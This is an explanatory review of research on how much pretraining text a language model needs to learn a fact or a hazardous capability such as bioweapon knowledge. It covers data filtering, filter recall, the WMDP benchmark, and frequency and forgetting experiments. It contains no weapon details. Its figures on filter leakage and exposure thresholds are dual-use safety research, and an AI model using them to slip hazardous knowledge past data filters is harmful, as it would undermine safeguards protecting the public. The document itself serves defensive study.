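# How much pretraining exposure a model needs to acquire a hazardous capability

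## What is being estimated, and why it cannot be measured directly

A large language model learns most of what it knows from an enormous collection of text, much of it copied from the web. Some of that text covers things developers want the model to be unable to help with, such as making biological weapons. One safeguard is to remove such text before training, and most leading developers do some filtering of this kind, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). But no filter catches everything. If a filter removes 98% of the dangerous text (the target material), the model still trains on the other 2%, which can be many documents in a collection of several hundred million. The practical question is whether the remaining text is enough to teach the model what the developer meant to keep from it.

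The answer affects how much filtering costs and how much harmless science it removes from the training data. If a model can learn the capability from a handful of documents, a filter has to catch nearly all of them, and a filter that strict also removes a great deal of ordinary biology. If it takes thousands, a cheaper, less accurate filter may be enough.

### Training and filtering

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The developer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, often billions of them) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. It is the average of −log *p* over the text's tokens, where *p* is the probability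 the model gave each token. With natural logarithms, −log *p* is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Researchers can compute the loss on any text, so the loss on medical articles the model has never seen roughly indicates how much medicine it has learned.

The simplest filter is a list of keywords. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on text from which they had removed biology that could be useful to weapon-makers. They had another language model compile 6,178 technical terms from papers in the target area, then flagged every document that contained at least two of them. This method is fast but crude, because the list includes broad terms such as "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics". A developer can discard the flagged documents or pass them to a classifier, a smaller model trained on labelled examples to estimate the probability that a document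 belongs to the target. The developer then discards documents that score above a chosen cut-off.

Recall and precision describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of the target material that the filter removes, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of the removed material that was target material. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but lowers precision. On test documents, the keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues had a recall of about 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%, depending on the test set. More than a third of the test documents were target material. Such documents are far rarer on the open web, so the same list will have lower precision there, flagging much more harmless text for each target document it catches.

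A filter's recall on test documents may also differ from its recall on the real corpus. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ranked several classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. When they added the top-ranked classifier to their filter as a second step, the resulting model scored slightly higher on questions about dangerous knowledge than a model trained on unfiltered data. They guess that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents. So the miss rate, which any estimate of the residue has to start from, is uncertain too.

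### Facts, styles, skills, capabilities and propensities

A filter may be meant to keep a model from learning a fact, a style, a skill, a capability or a propensity, and there is no reason to expect these all to require the same amount of text. In medicine, the usual adult dose of a common painkiller is a fact, and the clipped manner of a hospital discharge letter is a style. Converting a dose per kilogram into a volume of syrup is a skill, because the model has to apply a procedure to numbers it has not seen before. Seeing a patient through from first complaint to recovery is a capability, because it requires using many facts and skills in the right order and correcting mistakes along the way. A habit of telling people to see a doctor, whether or not they need one, is a propensity.

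*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the last distinction. It defines a capability as something that always improves the chance of success at a task when a system has more of it, whereas a propensity, a systematic tendency to behave in some way, can do harm by being too strong or too weak. Risk aversion is one of its examples, since a system can choose badly because it is reckless or because it is too cautious to act. The EU's code of practice for AI developers also lists a model's propensities as a source of risk separate from its capabilities, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

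The distinction matters for filtering because precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, which a filter may be able to find, while a tendency towards rudeness or compliance can develop from almost any text. O'Brien and colleagues offer this as a conjecture to explain why filtering seems to work better against unwanted science than against toxic language. The hazards considered here are capabilities, which consist of facts and skills.

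Much of the available evidence, however, concerns single facts, and a capability requires much more than knowing one fact. Suppose a task needs twenty facts and a model has an 80% chance of knowing each, independently of the others. It then has about a 1% chance of knowing all twenty. If the chance per fact rises to 95%, the chance of knowing all twenty rises to about 36%. These particular numbers are unreliable because real facts are not independent and a user can look up the missing ones. But they suggest that a model could lack a capability at levels of exposure that teach it most of the components, then acquire it rather quickly as exposure increases.

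### Three ways to state a dose

Toxicologists have a similar problem with contaminants in food and water, and their standard method for it is the benchmark dose. Their vocabulary fits here with small changes. An exposure is one occasion on which the model trains on text that states a given fact or shows a given skill. The dose is the amount of target material in training, and the response is its measured effect, such as accuracy on a test or loss on text from the target domain. A threshold is a dose below which the response cannot be distinguished from that of a model with no exposure.

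The same residue can look large or small depending on how one writes it down. Imagine a corpus of 500 billion tokens that contains 100,000 target documents of 1,000 tokens each. A filter with 98% recall leaves 2,000 of them. That is a count. Those documents hold 2 million tokens, or four in every million tokens of the corpus, which is a share. Spread evenly, they turn up once every 250 million tokens, which is an average interval. (The filter also shrinks the corpus a little, but too little to change these figures.)

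If the developer then trains on ten times as much text, and the new text contains none of the target material, the count stays the same and the share falls. If the new text has the same mix as the old, the count rises but the share doesn't change.

| Training corpus | Count of target documents | Share of tokens | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion tokens | 2,000 | 4 per million | 250 million tokens |
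| 5 trillion tokens, no new target documents | 2,000 | 0.4 per million | 2.5 billion tokens |
| 5 trillion tokens, same mix as before | 20,000 | 4 per million | 250 million tokens |

For documents of a fixed length, the interval is the reciprocal of the share, but it makes clearer how long the model has to forget between exposures. Two developers may be describing the same corpus when one reports leaving in "four parts per million" and the other "20,000 documents". Whether a model's learning depends on the count or the share is an empirical question, and the choice of unit can introduce an unstated assumption about the answer.

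These figures measure exposure to a whole subject, but a given fact will appear in only some of the documents. If one in a hundred states it, the model will see that fact twenty times in the 2,000 remaining documents, about once every 25 billion tokens.

An apparent threshold may be a real break in how the model learns, or only the point at which the test stops detecting anything. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this. The researchers trained models on protein sequences and removed viral proteins in nested sets, from all viruses and their close relatives down to only those that infect humans. This is close to varying exposure in a domain with real potential for misuse. Filtering raised the loss on viral proteins at every model size, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. On a harder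 test, predicting the effects of mutations, it produced a statistically significant drop in performance only in the two largest models. Someone who had trained only the smaller models and used only the harder test might have concluded that the viral data made no difference.

### Why no one has published the direct experiment

Measuring the required exposure directly would mean pretraining a set of large models from scratch, identical except for the amount of dangerous text each one sees, and then testing each for the hazardous capability. The experimenter would have to assemble a clean collection of hazardous text, build at least one model that had learned from it, and devise a test that a dangerous model would pass. Each of these would be a hazard if it leaked. For this reason, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) declined to write test questions on the most sensitive material for *The WMDP Benchmark*.

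Direct measurement is also expensive, because a dose-response curve needs several doses, preferably with repeats, and every point requires a complete training run. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their 6.9-billion-parameter models under a $476,000 computing contract, and they describe the models as uncompetitive with others of that size. Stella Biderman, who conceived that study, told Fortune (2025) that such work is rare in public research because it is slow and expensive. Biderman said companies could afford it but don't disclose the details of their pretraining. The information they do publish tends to be sparse. For example, the safety-filtering section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future models.

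Cheaper, smaller models don't solve the problem, because they fail the relevant tests however much hazardous text they are trained on. Rathi and Radford say they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show anything about dangerous capabilities. Even on medical exams, their models below the largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, were too weak for the scores to show whether filtering had any effect. The largest models also did poorly in early trials, until the researchers switched to a corpus with more educational text. Chen and colleagues did use text about real weapons, comparing models trained with and without it. But their unfiltered model answered only 33.7% of the hazard questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%, so even a perfect filter could have lowered the score by less than nine percentage points.

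The models people worry about score much higher. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) score between 78% and 86% on the biology questions of the same test.

### The substitutes

Researchers therefore study proxies, safer or easier stand-ins for the real hazard. Invented biographies are the most tightly controlled. Experimenters make up people, give each a birthplace, an employer and other details, and add their biographies to the training data a known number of times. Because these people do not exist, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else, so its exposure is known exactly. The drawback is that facts like a birthplace are among the simplest kinds of knowledge.

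Medicine is a closer stand-in for a hazardous capability. It is a large, technical body of knowledge with its own exams, and it borders on biology, so researchers can check whether a filter has damaged a neighbouring subject it should have spared. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine for models of up to about 1 billion parameters because its effects are measurable at that size. It measured them mostly by loss, including loss on the text of correct exam answers, since a small model's exam accuracy can stay near chance while its loss is already improving. However, medicine is an awkward guide to the effects of trace amounts because there is so much medical text. *DETER* removed the most medical-looking fifth of its corpus, by tokens, which is a vastly larger share than a residue of a few parts per million.

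The closest proxy for the hazard is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of Li and colleagues' Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions, written by specialists, on knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms a component of dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues removed anything sensitive. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* page explains that because the material is not itself unsafe, researchers can be fairly open about what they filtered and what happened. According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high score does not show that it could put the pieces together in the right sequence. WMDP-Bio therefore tests factual knowledge and provides little evidence about the capability itself.

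WMDP is not a very clean test of factual knowledge either. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46%. That is higher than the 33.7% that Chen and colleagues reported for their unfiltered model on their own selection of WMDP questions. O'Brien and colleagues also showed three capable language models the four answers without the question, and the models picked the right one 50% to 55% of the time. All three got the same 405 questions right this way, nearly a third of the test.

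This makes it much harder to plot response against dose. General training can make a model better at spotting the likely answer without any exposure to the target material, and the improvement looks just like learned biology. Chance also hides small gains. Over 1,273 questions, a model that guesses blindly will score within about 2.4 percentage points of 25% in 95 cases out of 100, so a model that had learned thirty of the answers from the residue could easily score no better than one that was guessing.

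O'Brien and colleagues corrected the test in two ways. They dropped the 405 guessable questions, which left 868, and their unfiltered model's accuracy fell from 53% on the full test to 43% on the remainder. They also built a version of 1,076 questions in which the options are not shown together. For each question, they compute the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjust it for length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. On that version the unfiltered model, which had all the target material in its training data, scored 36%. That is about eleven points above chance, and any effect of the dose has to be measured within that range.

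## How often facts occur in real corpora and whether models know them

The least expensive way to study exposure is to test existing models. When a model's pretraining corpus is public, researchers can count how often a fact appears in it, then ask the model a question about that fact. Repeating this for thousands of facts shows how accuracy varies with exposure. The facts are trivia, such as capitals, birthplaces and the occupations of footballers, and the researchers don't control how often each one appears in the web text.

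### The first large count

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted relevant documents using entity linking, software that finds names in a text and matches each one to a database entry, so that it doesn't confuse Florence the city with a person called Florence. They ran it over five corpora totaling 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They also ran it on two standard sets of trivia questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", every document that mentions both Dante and Florence counts as relevant.

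Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents, meaning those that mention both entities in a question-answer pair. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when its corpus held about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when it held about 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase. Counts of documents that mention only one of the two entities also correlated with accuracy overall. But they did not predict accuracy on questions whose entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, so the fame of either entity alone doesn't explain the trend.

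Some other factor could explain this correlation, so Kandpal and colleagues ran an experiment. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a corpus of web pages. They then took 100 questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model could seldom answer them. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, but this probably accounts for little of the drop.

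This was in effect a filtering experiment, and it shows that removing the documents removes the knowledge. However, it only compared keeping all of the relevant documents with removing all of them, so it doesn't show what would have happened if a few had remained.

### Better counts and better-documented models

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo-7B, whose corpus and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) are public. The study tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents in which a fact's subject and answer appear together. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and its probability of being recalled was 0.93. This figure describes averages over groups of facts, and individual facts are much less predictable. In English,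 accuracy reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and had barely improved by 1.7 trillion, about eight times as many. Most of the English facts were common enough that further exposure made little difference.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) counted more carefully in a much smaller corpus, English Wikipedia. To find the passages that mention an entity, they combined Wikipedia's hyperlinks, entity linking, and software that works out whom "he" or "the team" refers to. At least 97% of the passages they retrieved for an entity did mention it, compared with as little as 27% for a plain text search that included the entity's alternative names. They then trained 12 models of 170 million to 1 billion parameters on this corpus. The number of passages mentioning both a question's subject and its answer predicted accuracy better than Wikipedia page views, a common stand-in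 for frequency. On PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure entities, their models scored 66% where subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% overall.

A passage can mention both entities without answering the question, so Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, searched 97 million educational web pages for each question, kept those that contained the answer, and had a language model verify that each page answered the question. Models of about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions with over 50 verified pages as on questions with one to five. One of these models correctly answered about 20% of the Natural Questions items with verified pages, but only 0.8% of those for which the search found none.

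Gu and colleagues saw no such rise in models with 561 million parameters, and suggest that these models are too small to memorize the facts. But the models may simply be bad at answering questions, since they got under 3% right even when the prompt included the web passage containing the answer.

### Accuracy as a function of encounters

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, make the most explicit attempt to write down the curve relating how often a fact occurs to whether models know it. They trained eight models of four architectures, with roughly 200 million or 400 million parameters, on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. To measure how often a fact occurs, they counted the sentences that mention both its subject and its answer. To test whether a model knew the fact, they put each possible answer into a sentence ("The capital of Uganda is ...") and took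 the one to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

They considered a step function, where a model doesn't know a fact until it has seen it some number of times and knows it from then on. They rejected this because a model can answer correctly at one checkpoint and wrongly at a later one, and because it can often guess a fact from other facts. Instead they fitted a smooth curve for the probability of a correct answer after *x* encounters:

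*F*(*x*) = 1 − (*L*₀ + *x*₀ / (1 + *x*)^*α*)

Here *L*₀ is an error rate that no amount of exposure removes, and *x*₀ sets the starting point. The exponent *α* measures how quickly a given model learns. The best fit had *L*₀ = 0 and *x*₀ = 0.88 for all models, with *α* between 0.084 and 0.120. With these values, the formula gives the following accuracies.

| Sentences counted | Slowest learner (GPT-2 design, 209 million parameters) | Fastest learner (Llama design, 360 million parameters) |
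|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 40% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 62% |

The fit is poor for the most frequent facts. The two models in the table scored 83% and 85% on facts with at least 1,024 occurrences, so the real curve must climb more steeply than the fitted one at some point.

These studies differ on the effect of model size. Christoph and colleagues found that larger models did better than smaller ones on facts seen fewer than 1,024 times and about the same on more common facts. Gottesman and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with extra size helping on facts that appeared in 100 or more passages but doing little for rarer ones. The tests may partly explain this difference, since choosing among listed answers requires less knowledge than producing one. Kandpal and colleagues, whose models covered a far wider range of sizes, found that accuracy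 on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size. If that is right, estimates from small models overstate the exposure a large model needs.

### Why there is no clear threshold

If accuracy rises with the logarithm of frequency, going from 10 documents to 100 adds as much accuracy as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The first step takes 90 more documents and the second takes 9,000, so each added document raises accuracy more when there are few of them, and a small residue of hazardous documents cannot be assumed harmless. Such a curve has no threshold at which learning begins. One can only choose a level of accuracy and find the number of documents that reaches it, as toxicologists choose a benchmark response and find the dose that produces it.

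For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the document count that best separated the facts OLMo recalled from those it didn't. This cut-off was 108 documents for English, 12 for Spanish and 3,485 for Arabic. When they recalculated the English cut-off on random subsets of the facts, it ranged from 1 to 146 documents (a 95% interval), with almost no change in how well it separated the facts.

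Both cut-offs mostly reflect how many facts the model knew in each language. In a version of the English test with 914 facts, the rule "recalled if it appears in at least 108 documents" was right for 751, barely better than the 747 that would have been right by assuming the model knows everything. In Arabic, where the model knew little, only one fact reached the cut-off.

A smooth average doesn't prove that a model learns each fact gradually, though. If it learns each one abruptly, but some after 5 exposures and others after 5,000, its average accuracy over many facts will still rise gradually. Errors in the exposure counts would also hide a sudden rise. No particular count seems to guarantee recall. Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model every 20,000 steps and found that it had learned some facts it had seen only one to ten times since the last test, and had forgotten some it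 had seen more than 1,000 times.

The curve's position also depends on how one tests for knowledge. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer OLMo models on entities that appear exactly once in the corpus. A simple classifier reading the models' internal activations scored 84%, while the models' own answers scored only 54%, so a model that answers wrongly may still have retained something from a single exposure.

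### Errors in the counts and which way they point

A filter designer wants to know how much exposure produces a given accuracy. If researchers overcount exposures, they overestimate this amount, and a leaky filter looks safer than it is. Undercounting has the opposite effect.

The best-measured error is counting documents that name the entities without stating the fact. Kandpal and colleagues read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful. So where their curve shows 100 documents, the model may have seen the fact stated about 33 times, which would make the estimated exposure about three times too high. The overestimate is probably larger for famous pairs, since most documents that mention France and Paris don't say that Paris is the capital.

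Corpus counts can also be too low because they miss some statements of a fact. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) describes exact-match counts as a floor, because a different quotation mark or line break is enough to hide a copy. It also notes that public indexes leave out the separate mix of text on which the OLMo-2 models finish pretraining. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that accuracy on questions using an entity's main name tracked its mentions under all names, with the frequency of the main name itself adding little. A count of one name therefore leaves out text that the model has probably learned from. Repeated passes also cause undercounting, since a passage in a corpus that the model reads six times is six exposures.

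Counting a fact's occurrences in only one language can miss nearly all of a model's exposure to it. OLMo recalled 210 of the facts in Arabic, and 209 of them were below the Arabic cut-off. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly learned such facts from English text. Anyone looking only at the Arabic count would think the model had needed almost no exposure. Counts can also be too high when languages share an alphabet. "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so the French count includes English documents. Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with a count of zero because they considered it a probable linking error. This was sensible, but it also removed the cases that would have shown how often a model knows a fact that the count missed entirely. Experiments that plant invented facts avoid these problems.

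Guessing also makes the required exposure look too low, because the model gets credit for facts it hasn't learned, and common facts tend to be easier to guess. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) gives an example. Larger countries get more mentions in the corpus of OLMo-2-13B (correlation 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model asked which of two countries is bigger can do fairly well by naming the more familiar one. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026) warns that a model can be right without knowing the fact if it gives a frequent default answer. In Liu and colleagues' data, the surprising successes on rare facts cluster in questions with few possible answers, such as which continent a country is in.

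The effect of guessing depends on the test. Christoph and colleagues supplied the possible answers, and their fitted curve starts at 12% for facts with no counted occurrences. Gu and colleagues required models to produce the answer themselves, and the one model tested on unsupported questions scored about 1%. Kandpal and colleagues checked whether rare facts make harder questions, and found that people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But those people had the source text in front of them, so their accuracy reflects reading rather than guessing.

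Outsiders cannot make these counts for most deployed models because the training corpora are closed. For GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues took counts from OpenWebText, an open corpus of 39 gigabytes, and scaled them up to the presumed size of GPT-3's corpus. Facts rank in much the same order of frequency across the five corpora they counted, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, which gives this method some support. This agreement helps identify which facts are common, but it doesn't show how many times a model saw them. If a developer repeated or rewrote its best sources, the scaled count and the estimated exposure are too low. If it removed duplicates or filtered out the subject, both are too high.

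## Experiments that plant facts at known frequencies

Planting invented facts lets experimenters set exposure directly instead of estimating it from a corpus. They make up a subject, such as a spice or a government of Mars, write short texts about it, insert them into the training data a chosen number of times, and then test the model. The model never sees invented facts that are left out of the training data, so its accuracy on them shows how often it can guess correctly. Because the experimenters choose how often each fact appears, fame can't explain why the model does better on some facts than on others.

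Accuracy can be well above chance even at zero dose. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), Gaber, Dolev and colleagues made up facts about people with common first and last names. Models that had seen none of these facts still answered about 60% of four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers suspect that text about real people with those names helped, or that the questions were flawed. Invented text can also have a recognizable style, and *FictionalQA* (2025) warns that a model may learn that style rather than the facts.

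### How exposures add up and fade

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and inserted fictional encyclopedia entries into the training data. They inserted forty entries ten times each, word for word and 100 steps apart, another forty ten times each with different wording each time, and a third forty only once. (A step is one update of the model's parameters, here on a batch of about 4 million tokens.) They then continued ordinary training for another 1,500 steps. Throughout, they measured almost step by step the log-probability the model gave to the phrase that correctly completed a sentence about each entry.

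Each exposure raised this log-probability within a few dozen steps, and then it fell again. If the next exposure came before the gain had faded completely, it added to what remained. The increase was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, but it was no larger in models that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens than in those that had trained on 170 billion.

Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. Let *R*(*t*) be the fraction of the gain that remains *t* tokens after the last peak. Plotted against the logarithm of *t*, *R* fell in a nearly straight line. For the larger model at 500 billion tokens, tested on sentences it had seen word for word, *R* fell by 0.25 for every tenfold increase in *t*, and the line reached zero at about 100 billion tokens. These two numbers give the formula:

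*R*(*t*) = 0.25 × log₁₀(100 billion / *t*)

The model therefore keeps half the gain after 1 billion tokens, a quarter after 10 billion and nothing after 100 billion. Chang and colleagues infer that there is a "learnability threshold", a maximum interval between exposures to a fact. If the interval is longer, the model forgets each exposure before the next and won't learn the fact, however long training continues.

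Suppose that each exposure raises the log-probability by 0.2, which multiplies the probability by about 1.22, and that the gains add up and fade independently. If the fact appears every 25 billion tokens, the formula implies that just before the next exposure the model retains 15% of the latest gain, 7.5% of the one before and 3% of the one before that. Together these equal about a quarter of the gain from one fresh exposure.

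| Interval between exposures | Left of the latest exposure | Left of all exposures together | Probability compared with no exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 50% | 10.5 exposures | 8.2 times |
| 10 billion tokens | 25% | 0.86 exposures | 1.19 times |
| 25 billion tokens | 15% | 0.26 exposures | 1.05 times |
| 100 billion tokens or more | 0% | 0 | unchanged |

In the earlier example of a filtered corpus, the fact appeared every 25 billion tokens, well inside the threshold. Yet the model ends up only 5% more likely to produce the fact than if it had never seen it. More training at the same interval wouldn't help, because the effect of old exposures fades as fast as new exposures add to it. Chang and colleagues expect a fact inside the threshold to keep gaining until the model can state it, but that would require exposures to have some permanent effect or to reinforce one another.

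The figure of 100 billion tokens is very uncertain. The researchers observed forgetting over only about 6 billion tokens, so they had to extend the line about sixteenfold to reach zero. A slightly shallower slope, 0.20 instead of 0.25, would raise the estimate tenfold. Their estimates for the larger model range from 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the checkpoint, the test and whether the wording varied. Estimates for the smaller model at its two later checkpoints range from 13 billion to 135 billion. When the researchers trained the larger model with batches one-sixteenth the size, the estimates fell to between 2 billion and 9 billion. They caution that the true threshold may differ from these estimates and will vary between facts.

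Two later experiments followed forgetting for longer. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, replacing a little of the data with real documents. They compared the result with the developer's own run on otherwise identical data. One exposure made each token of a previously unseen document about 2% more probable on average, and for scientific papers the effect grew in proportion to the number of exposures, up to 32. Documents inserted early kept at most 21% of their peak gain by the end of training, more than 40 billion tokens later. The formula above predicts about 8%, but the learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the parameters) fell to zero over this stage, which should slow forgetting.

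In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) planted benchmark questions with their answers early in the training of a similar model. Questions repeated 144 times still had a detectable effect after roughly 150 billion more tokens, which suggests that heavy exposure has some permanent effect. The evidence is mixed, though, because they also found an effect for questions repeated four times but none for those repeated 12 or 36 times, which they attribute to differences between the groups of questions.

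Training on some documents can also raise the probability a model assigns to others it has never seen. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, scientific papers that they never inserted gained 0.042 in log-probability per token, apparently because the model had trained on other papers that they did insert. Inserting a paper added only another 0.023. These gains may reflect style and vocabulary rather than facts, but they are a reason not to treat the documents a filter misses as isolated exposures.

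### From exposures to correct answers

Gaber and colleagues measured how many exposures a model needs to answer questions correctly. Besides the facts about people, they invented 2,048 facts about things with made-up names, such as a spice called Arqous that comes from celery stalks. For each fact and language, a language model wrote 200 to 300 documents of about 20 tokens each, in styles such as blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. They mixed these documents at different rates into the pretraining data of 360-million-parameter models. They tested each fact with five four-option questions that did not appear in training.

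In English, accuracy began at 34% with no exposure, rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off at 96% near 1,000. Between these points it rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, as it did in the corpus studies. The Arabic and Russian curves had the same general shape but different levels of accuracy, possibly because the generated texts and questions differed in quality. By 300 exposures the model has learned most of what it will learn, so a filter designer cannot treat 300 as a safe limit.

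These exposures were also very close together. Models of this size trained on about 7.2 billion tokens, so 300 exposures come to one every 24 million tokens. By the formula above, a model would still retain about 90% of the effect of one exposure when the next arrived. The experiment shows how many exposures a small model needs when it has little time to forget between them.

Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment used far more exposure. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, with an algorithm adjusting how often four fictional texts were inserted. Every 1,000 steps, it compared the probability the model gave the correct answers with a steadily rising target, then inserted more text if the probability was below the target or less if it was above. By the end, it had inserted about 6.5 million tokens per text, and the model correctly answered 25% of questions about them.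 The 300 exposures in Gaber and colleagues' experiment total only 6,000 tokens, about a thousandth as many. As a share of the training data, the difference is about 37-fold.

But the minimum the model needed was lower than 6.5 million tokens. The algorithm began inserting text at the start of training, and the model presumably forgot much of it. Each text also held several facts, and the model had to produce the answers itself. When the same researchers planted multiple-choice questions with their answers throughout training, four repetitions raised accuracy on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 raised it by 19 points.

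### Facts learned in another language

A filter may work well in English and miss documents in other languages. To see how much such documents would teach a model about the same facts in English, Gaber and colleagues trained bilingual models and divided the invented facts into 16 groups. Each group had a different combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each language. They then fitted a line to the accuracy in language A:

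accuracy = *α* + *β*_A × *N*_A + *β*_B × *N*_B

Here *N*_A and *N*_B are the numbers of exposures in the two languages, *α* is the fitted accuracy with no exposures, and each *β* is the gain in accuracy per exposure. The ratio *β*_B / *β*_A compares the gain from an exposure in the other language with the gain from one in the test language. Averaged over both directions, the ratio was 0.9% for English and Arabic, so 1,000 exposures in one language raised accuracy in the other by as much as about nine exposures in that other language. The margin of error for that estimate includes zero. The ratio was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for English and Arabic in a 7-billion-parameter model.

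The higher figure for the larger model may be an artefact of fitting a straight line to a curve that flattens. With a logarithmic curve, the English–Arabic figures were 0.15% for the small model and 0.09% for the large one. The researchers still prefer the straight line because the curve's parameters are hard to separate.

This barrier does not seem to require differences in grammar or culture. The researchers also trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens, and facts did not transfer between the copies at all.

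This seems to conflict with the finding by Liu and colleagues that OLMo answered Arabic questions using facts it had probably learned from English, possibly because those facts were very common. If an English exposure has 1% of the effect of an Arabic one, 100,000 English documents have the same effect as 1,000 Arabic ones. A few missed documents would have no such effect. However, Gaber and colleagues deliberately spelled their invented names in each language's own script, so the names shared no tokens. Scientific text in other languages often keeps Latin names and chemical formulas, so it may transfer better.

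### Wording, timing and model size

Rewording a text sometimes teaches a model more than repeating it exactly. Chang and colleagues found that exact repetition produced larger gains at first but faster forgetting, and that the two methods ended up about equal. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had reported a large advantage for rewording, with recall of invented biographies rising from 9.7% to 96.6%. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, traced the disagreement to batch size. When they continued training a 7-billion-parameter model with small batches, exact repetition helped for about 20 exposures and then made the model worse, while cycling through paraphrases kept helping for about 40. With large batches, paraphrasing had no consistent advantage, and the general text in each batch seems to prevent the damage from repetition. Developers pretrain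 with large batches, so paraphrases of a document that filtering missed may teach a model little more than exact copies would.

A model may learn more facts from explanations of a document than from the document itself. Lee and colleagues took research papers, court opinions and medical case reports, and had a language model rewrite each as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page. They trained on one set of texts at every step for 100 steps, using the same number of tokens in each condition. In a test with large batches, multiple-choice accuracy on facts from the originals rose from 34.3% to 37.2% with exact copies, 37.5% with paraphrases, and 42.3% with explanatory rewrites and no originals. If this holds for hazardous material, a filter that removes the technical papers but misses the tutorials and forum threads about them may leave the more instructive texts in the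 training data. The gains are also small for 100 exposures, which suggests that facts in complex documents are much harder to learn than simple facts such as the origin of a spice.

Late exposures usually have more effect than early ones, because the model has less time to forget them. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) tested this in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, using strings that appeared eight times. At a constant learning rate, the median memorization score was 3.7 for strings that appeared early, 8.7 for those in the middle and 13.3 for those near the end. *Hubble* (2025) likewise found that models remember text less well when it is planted early in pretraining. But developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, which weakens late exposures. In one model trained this way, *Unmasking the Secret Code* found that scores fell as the last appearance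 moved later. Banaei and colleagues found that forgetting and the falling learning rate nearly cancelled out, so a document's position made little difference by the end of training. Memorization scores also varied with the gap between appearances, even when the last appearance came at the same time.

Larger models need fewer exposures. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy showed this in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), using random strings of 100 zeros and ones, which a model cannot guess from what it knows about language. They also found that models memorized faster as they trained. After learning one set of strings, their largest single-layer model could memorize some new ones after seeing them once. Chang and colleagues saw no such speed-up, but all their models had already trained on at least 170 billion tokens, so any improvement may have come earlier.

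### Recognition, recall and use

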